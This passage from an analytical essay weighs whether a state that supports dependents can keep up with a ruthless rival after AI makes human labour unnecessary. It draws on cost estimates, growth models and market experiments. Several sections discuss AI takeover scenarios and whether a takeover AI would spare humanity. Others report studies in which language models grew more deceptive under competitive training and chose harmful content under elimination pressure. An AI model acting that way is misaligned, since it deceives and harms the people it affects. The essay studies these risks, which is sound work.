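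A small model shows the difference. Arden and Brack each hold 50 units of fuel and race for an unclaimed deposit of 100. Each wins a share of the deposit in proportion to the fuel it burns on the way. If Arden burns a and Brack burns b, Arden finishes with

50 − a + 100a/(a + b)

If both want as much fuel as possible at the end, each does best to burn 25 when the other does, and both finish with 75. If they had split the deposit without racing, both would have finished with 100. An agreement to split it would prevent this waste.

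Now suppose Brack's rulers behave like Shulman's Locusts and care only about how much of the deposit they capture. They burn all 50 units. Arden's best reply is to burn about 21, which wins it 29% of the deposit and leaves it with about 59 units. If Arden copied Brack and burned everything, it would take half the deposit but finish with only 50 units. Brack will turn down an even split because it is already getting 71%. The two have the same engines and fuel, and Arden's only disadvantage is that it wants to have fuel left to use.

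In space this disadvantage may be small. Those who side with Shulman think a civilisation could send probes at almost the speed of light with a tiny fraction of its energy, so burning the rest would gain it little. Others reply that it could use the rest to send more ships and escorts for them. Neither side has done more than rough calculations, and the result would not apply directly to a race for minerals on Earth.

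Charters can fall on either side of Carlsmith's distinction, depending on what Brack's rulers want. If they would gladly support their people but fear falling behind Arden, both governments would gain from a deal in which both pay for that support. If they are indifferent to their people, the same deal only costs them money, and Arden would have to offer them something else or restrain them. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably need limits on purely expansionist rivals. He also finds this frightening, because whoever had the power to impose such limits could abuse it.

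### Whether competition rewards kindness

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025 that competition can create protective values as well as threaten them. Humans evolved friendship, kindness and a sense of justice under harsh competition, and Millidge thinks this happened because a group that works together defeats the same number of people fighting separately. Such a group stays together only if its members can punish cheats, and in his view anger, envy and moral rules serve this purpose. He gives liberal societies as a later example, since they let people with different beliefs work together and outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

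He also doubts that one ruthless type would take over everything. Plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight in a fairly uniform ocean, yet they remain very varied. Once a species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, much as weaker states band together against a leading one. An actor can be stronger than any other without being stronger than all the others combined, so the others can still resist it by forming a coalition. AI systems might cooperate better than people do, because they could inspect one another's thoughts and never forget a betrayal.

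This suggests that the reputation Arden gains from a charter might make up for the resources the charter takes. A state that keeps its word to people who cannot enforce it should be a reliable ally. But Brack's allies need only believe that Brack keeps its word to allies, and Brack can build that reputation without feeding anybody.

Millidge limited his argument to parties that have roughly equal power, can gain from each other, meet repeatedly and remember what happened. Dependents, by definition, don't meet the first two conditions. One reader of the published transcript asked whether competition had produced goodness mainly among humans of similar power, and found our treatment of other animals discouraging. Another could imagine a society of machines with trust, coalitions and play that had no place for people. Someone defending the talk conceded that cooperation "doesn't have to involve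 humans".

Another objection was that people who cooperate because it benefits them will stop when it no longer does. If competition rewards kindness only when it is useful, Arden's rulers could stop caring about the dependents while still treating Brack decently. Millidge's evolutionary account does allow for affection that people feel for its own sake and that lasts after it stops being useful. Whether machines or their owners would acquire that kind of affection is an open question.

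Mohseni (2026) models the point about power mathematically in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. In his model, humans and AI bargain over one unit of resources. If the AI is only a tool, the people who control it bargain in its place, so the model also fits Arden's dependents and their rulers. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks broke down, which for the weaker side can be less than it had before the two sides met.

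Let x be the share that would leave people as well off as they were before AI, and θ the fraction of full output that the machines could produce without them. Suppose the stronger side does not care about people at all, and that x is also enough to keep human workers productive. Both sides can then do better than they would alone only if

θ < 1 − x

If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need a tenth of them to be as well off as before, so x is 0.1. Trade can secure that tenth as long as the machines alone would produce less than 90% of full output. Dependents add nothing to output, so θ is 1 and trade secures nothing for them. They can still keep their tenth if a breakdown would cost the other side more than a tenth of its full output, for example through sabotage. Otherwise they need the other side to care about them. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that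 growing AI capability will take away people's usefulness and their power to do serious damage.

In his model, selection acts on care itself. If AI variants that keep more for themselves spread faster, caring variants last only while something reliably penalises the uncaring ones. Among states, an alliance might impose that penalty by refusing to trade with any government that dropped its charter.

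Rivalry between the powerful protects people who can take something valuable with them when they leave. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a superintelligence that can either rob people outright, after which they flee to a rival that steals less, or skim a little from them every year. Suppose robbery brings in 10 this year and 2 in every later year, while skimming brings in 6 every year. Skimming is the better choice if the superintelligence gives each year's income more than half the weight of the previous year's. It holds back because people who flee would take their output to the rival. If Arden's dependents fled to a neighbour, Arden would lose no output and would save a trillion euros a year.

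Being even slightly useful to AI systems might protect people, though perhaps not for long. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems that people can restore when they fail. Selection can favour systems that give people a share of resources, because human help insures the systems against failure. But if the total amount of human help is fixed, doubling the number of systems halves the help available to each. The share that maximises a system's growth therefore never rises as the number of systems increases, and it may fall.

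### What a charter can put off

A protective institution cannot postpone providing food, water, shelter, medical care and physical safety, because people who go without them die or suffer lasting harm. It also cannot postpone caring for children, because in thirty years they will be adults. It needs air defences and shelters in place before Brack makes a threat, so it has to pay some of the cost of defending vulnerable people early.

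Comfort above a decent minimum can wait, and so can most of the gains from growth. This matters especially for proportional upkeep, because after tenfold growth, a tenth of what Arden then owed would still buy the original standard of living. Arden could pay that tenth each year and put off the rest, which would make its upkeep nearly fixed while the contest lasted. Plans to support larger populations can wait as well, since those people do not exist yet, and here Shulman's argument applies almost unchanged. Other items cannot be put off without loss. A neglected water system will cost more to rebuild later than to maintain now, and an elderly person whose pension increase is delayed by thirty years will probably never receive it.

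Shulman's race ends when there are no more reachable galaxies to claim, but rivalry between states has no such endpoint. A government that promises higher payments once Brack is no longer a danger can keep delaying them by judging that Brack is still dangerous. The increase would be harder to delay if it were tied to a fixed date or a set level of output.

Arden's rulers might not keep a promise to pay more later, even if it set a date. Mohseni notes, drawing on the theory of conflict, that a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. Arden's rulers would grow stronger during the thirty years of waiting, while its dependents would not. Arden could give its dependents shares in its industries now, with dividends that begin later, so that default would mean confiscating property. Default would then alarm other owners more, because they might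 wonder whether they were next. The shares would still need courts willing to enforce them and machines that obeyed the courts. Arden would have to maintain both from the first year, along with its people's right to vote, even if it put off every payment above the minimum.

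## Estimates of what keeping people costs

Arden's bill of €10,000 a head was an invented figure. Estimates of what it would take to keep humanity alive run from several per cent of today's output to a trillionth of what a future civilisation could use. They differ in what they include, from only the energy in people's food to the whole planet people live on, and in the total they are divided by, from one year's output to all the galaxies within reach.

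### Energy for the body

The lowest possible estimate counts only the energy people need for metabolism. A human body runs on about 100 watts, or roughly 2,100 kilocalories of food a day, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, uses these figures to show how little power a superintelligent AI would need to keep humanity alive if it wanted to.

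World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That is an average of about 19 terawatts. Human metabolism uses about 800 gigawatts, equivalent to about 4% of that supply. For Arden's 100 million people, the figure is 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. If world supply kept growing at its 2025 rate of 1.7% a year, 800 gigawatts would fall to 0.1% of the total in about 220 years. At 10% a year, it would take about 39 years.

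Nobody could live on this budget, because crops need fertiliser and machinery, and people also need heating, clean water and hospitals. Today's energy supply is about 2,400 watts a person, 24 times what the body uses. About two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat, as the think tank Ember notes in a foreword to the review. A decent life therefore probably takes well under 2,400 watts, though far more than 100.

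### A minimum income

A dollar figure covers more of what people need than a figure in watts does. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) raised the line for extreme poverty from $2.15 to $3.00 a day, in international dollars, which adjust for differences in prices between countries. The new line is based on the median of the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries. Those lines typically cover food, clothing and shelter. The median was Burkina Faso's, at $3.04, which the bank's researchers rounded to $3.00.

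Three dollars a day is $1,095 a year, or about $8.8 trillion for 8 billion people. World output per person was $21,405 in 2024 in the same units and the same 2021 prices, according to World Bank estimates in Statistics Times' *Gross World Product per capita* (2025). Giving everyone the minimum would therefore take 5.1% of world output. (Dividing by output in current prices gives 4.5%, but that mixes the prices of two different years.)

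If the minimum stays fixed while output grows, its share of output shrinks. The table shows how long that share would take to fall below 0.1% of world output with a constant population. The second and third rows use the World Bank's higher poverty lines of $4.20 and $8.30 a day, which are typical of lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries. In the last row, everyone gets as much as the world now produces per person.

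| Upkeep per person per year | Share of world output in 2024 | Years at 3% growth | Years at 10% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,095 | 5.1% | 133 | 41 | 15 |
| $1,533 | 7.2% | 145 | 45 | 16 |
| $3,030 | 14% | 168 | 52 | 19 |
| $21,405 | 100% | 234 | 72 | 26 |

The wait until the promise costs less than 0.1% of output depends more on growth than on generosity. Raising the promise from the extreme-poverty line to today's average output makes it almost twenty times as generous, but adds only 31 years at 10% growth. Slowing growth from 10% to 3% adds 92 years even for the cheapest promise. Output per person has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1990, and at that rate the extreme-poverty line would stay above 0.1% of output for about 210 years. The short waits all depend on AI speeding up growth.

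The extreme-poverty line of three dollars a day measures household consumption, so it also leaves out the courts that enforce a charter and the air defences that protect people from a rival. The World Bank recommends national lines for judging poverty within a country. Arden's €10,000 is about nine times the extreme-poverty line, if a euro buys roughly what an international dollar does. It takes 5% of Arden's output, about the same share of world output that the extreme-poverty line takes, because Arden produces over nine times as much per person as the world average. Arden could provide the extreme-poverty minimum for about half a per cent of its output.

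### When necessities become dearer

The table assumes that the things people need stay at the same price while the economy grows, which may be wrong for anything machines cannot make more of. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2018) models an economy in which human and machine labour are interchangeable. Extra machine labour lowers wages and raises the return on the other inputs to production. If machines and all those other inputs can multiply, output grows quickly and wages may hold up. But if production also needs land, a growing amount of machine labour competes for a fixed supply of it, real wages fall, and landowners take the gains. Even if industry needed no land, wealthy buyers could bid up the price of housing.

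Korinek (2021) pointed out that in a competitive market, a person whom a machine can replace earns no more than the machine costs to use. If the machine costs $1 a day and staying alive costs $3, the person needs another $2 from elsewhere. Korinek and Stiglitz call this a "Malthusian destiny", after Thomas Malthus, who feared that population growth would keep most people near subsistence, but they think governments can prevent it. Taxing land does not reduce the amount of land, so a government can tax landowners' windfall to compensate everyone else without discouraging production.

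Arden could pay for its charter with such a tax, but the tax only determines who pays. The land that dependents live on still can't be used for anything else. Suppose a fifth of Arden's upkeep, €2,000 a head, goes on land and the rest on goods whose prices stay flat. If the price of land rises in step with output, then after tenfold growth upkeep is €28,000 a head, or 1.4% of output instead of the 0.5% it would be if land prices also stayed flat. Because the land part of upkeep grows in proportion to output, keeping dependents at a fixed standard of living always takes more than 1% of output, however rich Arden becomes.

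Upkeep costs more if land takes a growing share of all income, which Korinek and Stiglitz expect when machines and capital are poor substitutes for land. In the example, if land rents started at 5% of Arden's output and the dependents occupied a fifth of the land by value, their land alone would cost 1% of output. If rents then rose to half of output, it would cost 10%. The more the economy depends on a single scarce input, the closer the cost of upkeep, as a share of output, comes to the share of that input the dependents use.

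Horses are the usual warning about what happens to workers who cost more than they earn. The number of horses in the United States fell steeply as cars, lorries and tractors spread. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, brings this up in *But why would the AI kill us?*, and Yudkowsky uses it against people who expect trade to protect humanity. They rely on the law of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make its own hot dogs and buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, the totals drop to 25 and 45. But this calculation assumes that the Sylvanians go on existing. Like horses after the car arrived, they could still do useful work that is worth less than the cost of keeping them alive.

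The analogy works well for wages but much less well for upkeep. Horses owned no land and had no vote, and their owners could reduce their numbers by breeding fewer of them. A country buying millions of cars could surely have afforded hay for its old horses, but most owners had no reason to buy it. Soares observes that people keep many of the remaining horses because they like having them around. Those horses are in much the same position as Arden's dependents.

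### The price of a habitable planet

People need breathable air and a tolerable climate, and nobody charges for them. To keep Earth habitable, Arden gives up whatever else it could have done with the land, the oceans and the atmosphere. That is almost nothing while nobody wants them for anything else, but it grows as industry expands.

Feeding one person today takes roughly 2,000 square metres of cropland. Solar panels on that land, yielding 10 watts per square metre averaged over the year, would produce 20 kilowatts, which is 200 times the power in the person's food. Arden loses nothing by farming the land if it already has more electricity than it can use. But if electricity is what limits its machines, feeding each dependent uses land that could power a small computing cluster. A factory that turned electricity into food, even at only 10% efficiency, would limit the loss to 1 kilowatt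 per person and free the land.

Waste heat is harder to avoid. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and today's 19 terawatts are tiny compared with the 120,000 terawatts of sunlight that Earth absorbs. But if energy use grew by 10% a year, mostly from nuclear fission or fusion, the waste heat would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight in about 44 years. Averaged over the globe, that would have more than half the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Arden would have to limit heavy industry on Earth or move it into space. Brack could keep expanding its industry until its machines overheated, and machines can stand more heat than people. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, describes a scenario in which an AI boils off the oceans to cool its computers.

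Arden also can't keep the planet habitable by itself, because Brack's heat and pollution would reach it. Without an agreement with Brack or the power to stop it, Arden could only move its people into shelters. Shelters might be cheaper than preserving the planet, but many people would not consider life in a shelter a kept promise.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, considers AI systems that have seized power and are expanding their industry as fast as they can. He guesses that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Preserving Earth would take more resources than sheltering people, but probably less than a billionth of what the AIs could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads, or digital copies of their minds, might use a trillionth. Greenblatt counts uploading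 as death for anyone who would object to it on reflection, and a protective charter would presumably have to do the same.

Paul Christiano reached similar figures in a reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping Earth livable would slow it by closer to a month than a year. He thought climate damage from rapid industrialisation was a much more likely danger than the loss of sunlight. Neither he nor Greenblatt calculated the delay in detail, so these are informed guesses. They also apply to an industry that will spread far beyond Earth. For a state confined to its own territory, the land its people live on is a much larger fraction of its resources.

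### Whether anyone would spare the sunlight

A very advanced civilisation might surround the Sun with solar collectors, called a Dyson sphere, and leave Earth in the dark. Yudkowsky gives Earth's share of the Sun's light as 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one part in 2.2 billion, so an AI that left a gap for Earth would lose that fraction of its energy. The actual loss would be somewhat higher. If Anyone Builds It explains that collectors nearer the Sun normally orbit faster than Earth, so a gap would not stay lined up by itself. The collectors' infrared radiation would also overheat the planet unless it was aimed elsewhere.

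Yudkowsky denies that people would be saved just because keeping them takes so little. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, which he puts at $170 billion, is $77, and Arnault will not send you that sum just because he can afford it. He would also have to want to. Likewise, he argues, an AI with no interest in people would take the last billionth of the sunlight because it would still gain slightly from it.

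Christiano accepts that an entirely indifferent AI might kill people for their resources, but he thinks complete indifference is unlikely. Keeping people alive would take so small a share of an AI's resources that even very slight concern would be enough. He points out that most human societies would spend more than a trillionth of their resources, about $100 a year for all of humanity, on things they hardly care about, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they doubt exist. He thinks an AI that had learned from people and dealt with them could easily pick up that much concern. Soares replied that an AI might well care slightly about something like humans and then build an improved version of them, just as people who set out to preserve nature may redesign it to suit their own taste.

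A different objection, from a commenter on Greenblatt's notes, is that an AI might care about people a little and still prefer the resources it would give up to keep them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Even a billionth of the reachable universe is a lot in absolute terms. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on humanity's prospects under superintelligent AI, puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion, so a billionth is about four galaxies. Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant a willingness to give up the resources, and that most people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

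So they agree that sparing Earth would take very little of an AI's resources in the long run, but disagree about whether an AI would want to do it. Arden's charter already commits it to supporting its dependents, so Yudkowsky's objection gives it no reason to expect failure. Its survival depends only on how far that support sets it back against Brack. The objection would apply if people who feel nothing for the dependents took control of Arden. If Yudkowsky is right, they would repeal the charter even though doing so would free up almost no resources.

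### Rising standards

The estimates that put the cost at a tiny percentage all assume that the guaranteed minimum stays fixed while the economy grows. In practice, minimums tend to rise. The World Bank notes that national poverty lines go up with income, and in 2025 it raised its line for upper-middle-income countries by 21%, partly because the minimum standard of living expected in those countries had risen.

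If the guaranteed minimum grows half as fast as output, its share of world output takes about twice as long to fall from 5.1% to below 0.1% as it would if the minimum stayed fixed. The fall takes roughly 270 years at 3% growth, 80 at 10% and 30 at 30%. In the growth models, a bill that grew half as fast as capital left Arden at 60% of Brack's size, compared with 80% for a fixed one.

Under proportional upkeep, the share of resources spent on people never falls. For a civilisation spanning the reachable universe, keeping Earth habitable might take a few galaxies' worth of resources, whereas giving people a twentieth of everything would take 200 million galaxies' worth. Christiano's and Greenblatt's figures cover only keeping people alive, so they don't apply to giving people a constant share of the future.

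### Contests that come early

A fixed cost can leave an institution smaller than its rival even after the cost has become a tiny share of its output. With 10% growth, Arden's fixed upkeep drops below 0.1% of its output after about four decades. By then Arden is only about four-fifths of Brack's size, because the money it spent in the first years would have kept growing. The later percentages measure how much the charter still costs each year and leave out the growth Arden has already lost.

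The handicap therefore depends heavily on how rich the two states are when their people become dependents. If both had grown fifty times richer by then and were still equal, Arden's spending of €10,000 a person would take 0.1% of its output. If a quarter of output is available for investment, as before, that is 0.4% of the surplus, and Arden would settle at 99.6% of Brack's size. If AI made people unnecessary at today's level of world output, supporting everyone at the World Bank's poverty line of $3.00 a day would take a fifth of the surplus, and supporting them at its $8.30 line would take more than half.

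A contest could also come in the first year, if both states put everything they can spare into a crash programme to gain a *decisive advantage*, a lead in power too large for any rival or coalition to overturn. Arden can spare €4 trillion and Brack €5 trillion, the same ratio as in the earlier war example, so the contest function again gives Arden a 44% chance of winning at m = 1 and a 25% chance at m = 5. Arden would have an almost even chance in both cases if its upkeep had already fallen to 0.1% of output while the two states were still equal in size.

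Delay can matter even more than money. Christiano thinks keeping Earth livable might cause a delay of about a month. If a state starts a month later than its rival and both economies double every year, its economy is about 6% smaller than the rival's at any given moment. If they double every month, it is half the size. A delay that forfeits less than a billionth of the resources available in the long run could therefore determine who gets them.

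Christiano thinks the most likely way for humanity to die after an AI takeover is in a war between AI systems, which might wreck the planet or seize people's resources to gain a few days, even if none of them would have done so in peacetime. Greenblatt likewise thinks slight concern for people would not be enough to protect them in an industrial race if the participants could not coordinate and sparing people took a substantial fraction of any one participant's resources. Soares doubts that such fights would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage fairly easily. A quick contest would spare Arden decades of falling behind, but it would also take place before growth had made the charter's demands small relative to Arden's resources.

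## Experiments on competition and the treatment of third parties

Christiano expects even slight concern for people to keep them alive. Economists have measured how much concern people show when they can earn money by letting a stranger or an animal suffer, and whether competition weakens that concern. In the typical experiment, a trader can give up a few euros to protect somebody who offers nothing in return. This third party is in the same position as Arden's dependents, and a trader who takes the money abandons them, so almost all of these experiments model abandonment. They rarely model elimination, because traders who refuse the money are unharmed and still receive their fee for taking part.

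### A mouse's life for ten euros

In 2013, the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published an experiment in which people chose between money and the life of a laboratory mouse. As Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* explains, the mice were young and healthy but lacked genetic traits that the laboratory needed. The laboratory would have killed them, but the experimenters bought and looked after the ones that participants saved.

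In an experiment by Falk and Szech, one group of 124 people decided alone whether to take €10 and let a mouse die. In a second group, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. A third group traded in a larger market, with seven buyers and nine sellers according to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013). Of those deciding alone, 46% accepted the death for €10. In the two-person market, 72% of sellers accepted it for €10 or less, as did 76% in the larger market. Falk and Szech concluded that markets tend to lower moral values.

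According to a passage from the *Science* study quoted in *Markets Tempt*, 22% of traders in the two-person market and 24% in the larger one never made a deal. In another version of the experiment, 27% of people deciding alone refused even €50.

Prices in the larger market could fall even if nobody's values changed, though Falk and Szech also treated the decline as a sign of moral erosion. With nine sellers and seven buyers, two sellers always fail to find a buyer and have a reason to undercut the rest. Each seller also has an excuse, because if the other eight are willing to sell, seven mice will die whether or not the ninth refuses. Arden's parliament could excuse a repeal in the same way if it believed that Brack would soon dominate the world and leave everyone's dependents unprotected anyway.

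### Markets or repetition

Falk and Szech compared a single decision made alone with ten rounds of trading, so repetition, rather than the market, could have caused the difference. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir separated the two explanations in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020, published in a journal in 2023). The third party was a leprosy patient in India. The experimenters would donate 60 Swiss francs (about $65) for the patient's operation unless participants in Zurich chose to split 20 francs between themselves. In a separate group of 62 people, 61 expected most others to call taking the money inappropriate.

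Some participants bargained in pairs, as in Falk and Szech's two-person market, and others decided alone whether to accept each possible split. The table gives the share willing to take 10 francs or less, based on each person's least generous round in the ten-round versions.

| | One decision | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

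Repetition had a large effect, but the researchers could not distinguish the market's effect from chance. Neither experiment shows that markets erode moral values, though the researchers do not claim that markets never do.

The share of people accepting 10 francs or less stayed about the same across the ten rounds, but it was made up of different people in different rounds. Of the 98 people who decided alone for ten rounds, 41 named the same price every time. Of those 41, about 41% would take 10 francs or less, as in the single decision. Among the other 57, the figure was 89% in their least generous round and 42% in their most generous. Bartling and his co-authors suggest that some people treat one good choice as permission for a worse one later.

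A binding charter could help by giving rulers fewer occasions to waver. If Arden's parliament voted every year on whether to suspend the guarantee, and had a 5% chance of doing so each time, the chance of at least one suspension in ten years would be 40%. With only one such vote a decade, it would be 5%. But the experiment may exaggerate the temptation, because the researchers carried out only one randomly chosen round. A person who gave way once therefore had at most a one in ten chance of depriving the patient of the operation, whereas a parliament's decision to suspend payments would certainly take effect.

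### Customers who pay to avoid harm

Protection can also survive competition if customers pay for it. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) set up a laboratory market in which firms could make a product cheaply and harm a bystander, or spend more and reduce the harm. In Switzerland, many firms and buyers kept choosing the less harmful product, and buyers paid extra for it. In an earlier version, Bartling and Weber (2013) report that this behaviour generally persisted when sellers faced more competition and when buyers had limited information.

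The harmful product was considerably more common in China than in Switzerland. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2014) also found that buyers showed less concern for the bystander than people making a comparable choice alone, although this gap was much smaller in Switzerland. With only two countries, it is hard to tell which difference between them mattered.

This design comes closer to modelling dilution, because it measures how much of the market the protective product keeps. A protective firm does not have to shrink if its customers cover the extra cost. Arden could benefit in the same way if foreign buyers paid more for goods from states with charters.

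Economic growth might increase that willingness to pay. Bartling, Valero and Weber found in another laboratory market that raising buyers' incomes increased the share of socially responsible products they bought. If the same holds outside the laboratory, growth would make foreign buyers more willing to help pay for Arden's charter. But this effect depends on those buyers' own incomes rising. After AGI, a few owners of machines might hold most of the buying power, and their preferences could be quite unlike those of the Swiss students in the experiment.

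### Forty-five designs for one question

These results disagree partly because the experiments differ. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked independent research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then ran 45 of the designs with 18,123 participants. In one design, people moved sliders to the middle of a scale, with or without a £10 prize for the best of 25, and then chose how much of 50p to give to charity. In another, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and could win a bonus by exaggerating.

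On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the competitive group would behave worse than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs in ten, even with unlimited participants. Huber and colleagues calculate that a single experiment could produce anything from −0.477 to 0.308, so the result of any one design is a poor guide to how competition affects behaviour in general.

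Only nine of the 45 designs measured donations to charity, the closest measure to supporting a dependent. Twenty-three measured cheating or deception, and a person who exaggerates a puzzle score may still be willing to feed a stranger. The small average effect is therefore weak evidence about charters in particular. It does suggest that competition alone does not make most people callous, so a theory of why charters fail probably needs a stronger force, such as fear of a rival or the faster growth of states without charters.

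### Stakes, time and rules

In these experiments, protecting a third party costs participants only small sums. Arden would give up a trillion euros a year, and its survival might be at risk. It is unclear how much this difference biases the results, or in which direction. Someone who gives up €10 to save a mouse might not give up €10,000, but people might also take more care over 100 million lives than over one mouse that the laboratory was going to kill anyway.

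The sessions in Zurich lasted an hour or an hour and a half. Earnings in one round did not strengthen a participant's position in the next, so someone who turned down 10 francs in the first round had just as good a chance of earning money in the second. The experiments therefore leave out the compounding that makes Arden fall behind Brack in the growth equations. They also leave out selection, since no traders went bankrupt and no newcomers copied the successful ones.

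Participants also could not change the rules. Falk and Szech's nine sellers could not sign an agreement to keep their mice alive, punish a seller who broke it, or tax sales to pay for a rescue, and nobody could make a binding promise before the bargaining began. The experiments can therefore show how tempting it is to abandon third parties when no charter exists, but they do not test how well a charter would protect them. A closer test would let some participants bind themselves in advance, let earnings grow from round to round, and remove those who fell too far behind.

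### AI agents under competition

Simulations with AI agents can include some of these missing features, and they may be more directly relevant to a world in which machines do most of the work. But AI agents are unreliable stand-ins for people. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, settled less reliably than human traders at the price where supply equals demand. It tested them in *double auctions*, where buyers and sellers both post offers. Falk and Szech's markets and the leprosy experiment used the same kind of auction.

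In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when competition shapes the agents themselves. They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Another model played an audience of 20 characters, who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained the writers on the winning messages and discarded the losing ones, which resembles the imitation Alchian described among firms. In one version, they also trained the writers to predict what the audience thought.

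The table shows results for the version that also used the audience's thoughts. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus the 50% expected if the two were equally good. The last column gives the share of messages that another AI model judged to misrepresent a product or spread disinformation.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (percentage points) | Misleading messages before and after training |
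|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% to 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The much-quoted rise of 188.6% in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% on social media. The 6.3% gain in sales and 14% rise in deceptive marketing that El and Zou's abstract reports together come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain, the larger of the two, increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%, from 2.3% to 2.4% of messages. Winning more often did not always require much more deception, and Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate.

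This is abandonment through training, since the models became less likely to follow a rule they had been given. But the people they misled were the same customers and voters they were trying to persuade. Dependents have no purchase or vote to offer, so an institution gains nothing by persuading them.

Caring too much about the other side can also threaten an agent's survival. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated sellers who know better than their customers which treatment the customers need. When sellers were instructed to value the total benefit to everyone, they priced the expensive treatment below its cost. An honest seller would lose money on every such sale and, in a market where sellers can go bankrupt, would eventually disappear. This is one of the few results that bear on whether competition eliminates such agents, although the simulated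 markets lasted only one round and the customers were again trading partners rather than third parties.

Other agents do not always lose when one agent does well. *CEO Arena* (2026) had language models run competing firms and compared each model with a simple rule-following program in the same position. On average, Sol earned about $132,000 more than the program but lowered the market's total score by about $90,000, while Astra earned $116,000 more and raised the total by $467,000. Each average comes from three runs, and the affected firms were rivals that could respond.

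In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), agents invested in internet memes by choosing which to post and in which online community. Some memes contained slurs, mocked disabled people or spread invented claims about public figures. The people targeted had no part in the game and could not respond. Under low pressure, agents only tried to earn approval from other users, while under high pressure they had to reach a target to stay in the game.

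The threat of elimination made all ten models choose harmful memes more often, by 14.8 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.1, the share rose from 39% to 61%. The agents adopted the more harmful strategy from the first round, before losing any money. They also mentioned the harm less often. When asked about 92 memes outside the market, the models called 81 harmful, but under pressure in the market they acknowledged harm in only 49 of the same memes.

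Choosing more harmful memes often did not raise a model's return. Six of the ten models earned a lower return under high pressure than under low pressure. GPT-5.1's return fell to less than a sixth of its low-pressure level, while moderators removed 43% of its posts, up from 13%. In tournaments between agents, those that chose fewer harmful memes finished higher overall. That ranking depends on the rewards and removal rates Sakib and colleagues chose, so it is not evidence that real markets reward restraint. But the agents did not know those settings, and many of them gave up protecting people without earning a higher return.

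## Companies that promised to support people they no longer needed

The people in those experiments had to resist temptation for about an hour. During the twentieth century, many American companies promised to pay their workers' pensions and medical bills for life. Their retirees are the closest thing in business to Arden's dependents. A retired car worker no longer does anything for the firm, but the firm still owes him these benefits. A newer rival with hardly any retirees owes almost nothing.

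The comparison is imperfect because the retirees had already given something in return. Their benefits were part of their pay, and Cooney (2002), in *Steel*, a report for the US Congress, adds that steel companies granted them to get workers to accept job cuts. Over the whole life of the promise, the firm's net cost was therefore less than the benefits it paid. But the firm had used up the value of the retirees' work long before the bills arrived, and by then its position against a rival without retirees was much like Arden's against Brack.

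### Why the bill per car rises

Suppose a carmaker builds 2 million cars a year with 100,000 workers and supports 50,000 retirees at $8,000 each per year, or $200 per car. Thirty years later, it has lost half its customers and bought better machines. It now builds 1 million cars a year with 30,000 workers and supports 150,000 retirees, which costs $1,200 per car. A rival that opened last year with the same machines has no retirees to support.

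Automation does not cause this trouble by itself, because a firm saves money when a worker who costs $80,000 a year retires on $8,000. If the carmaker had kept its customers, the same 150,000 retirees would cost it $600 a car, so falling sales account for half of the final bill per car. A bigger bill per car also forces a firm to raise its prices or spend less on new models, and either will probably lose it more customers and raise the bill per car again.

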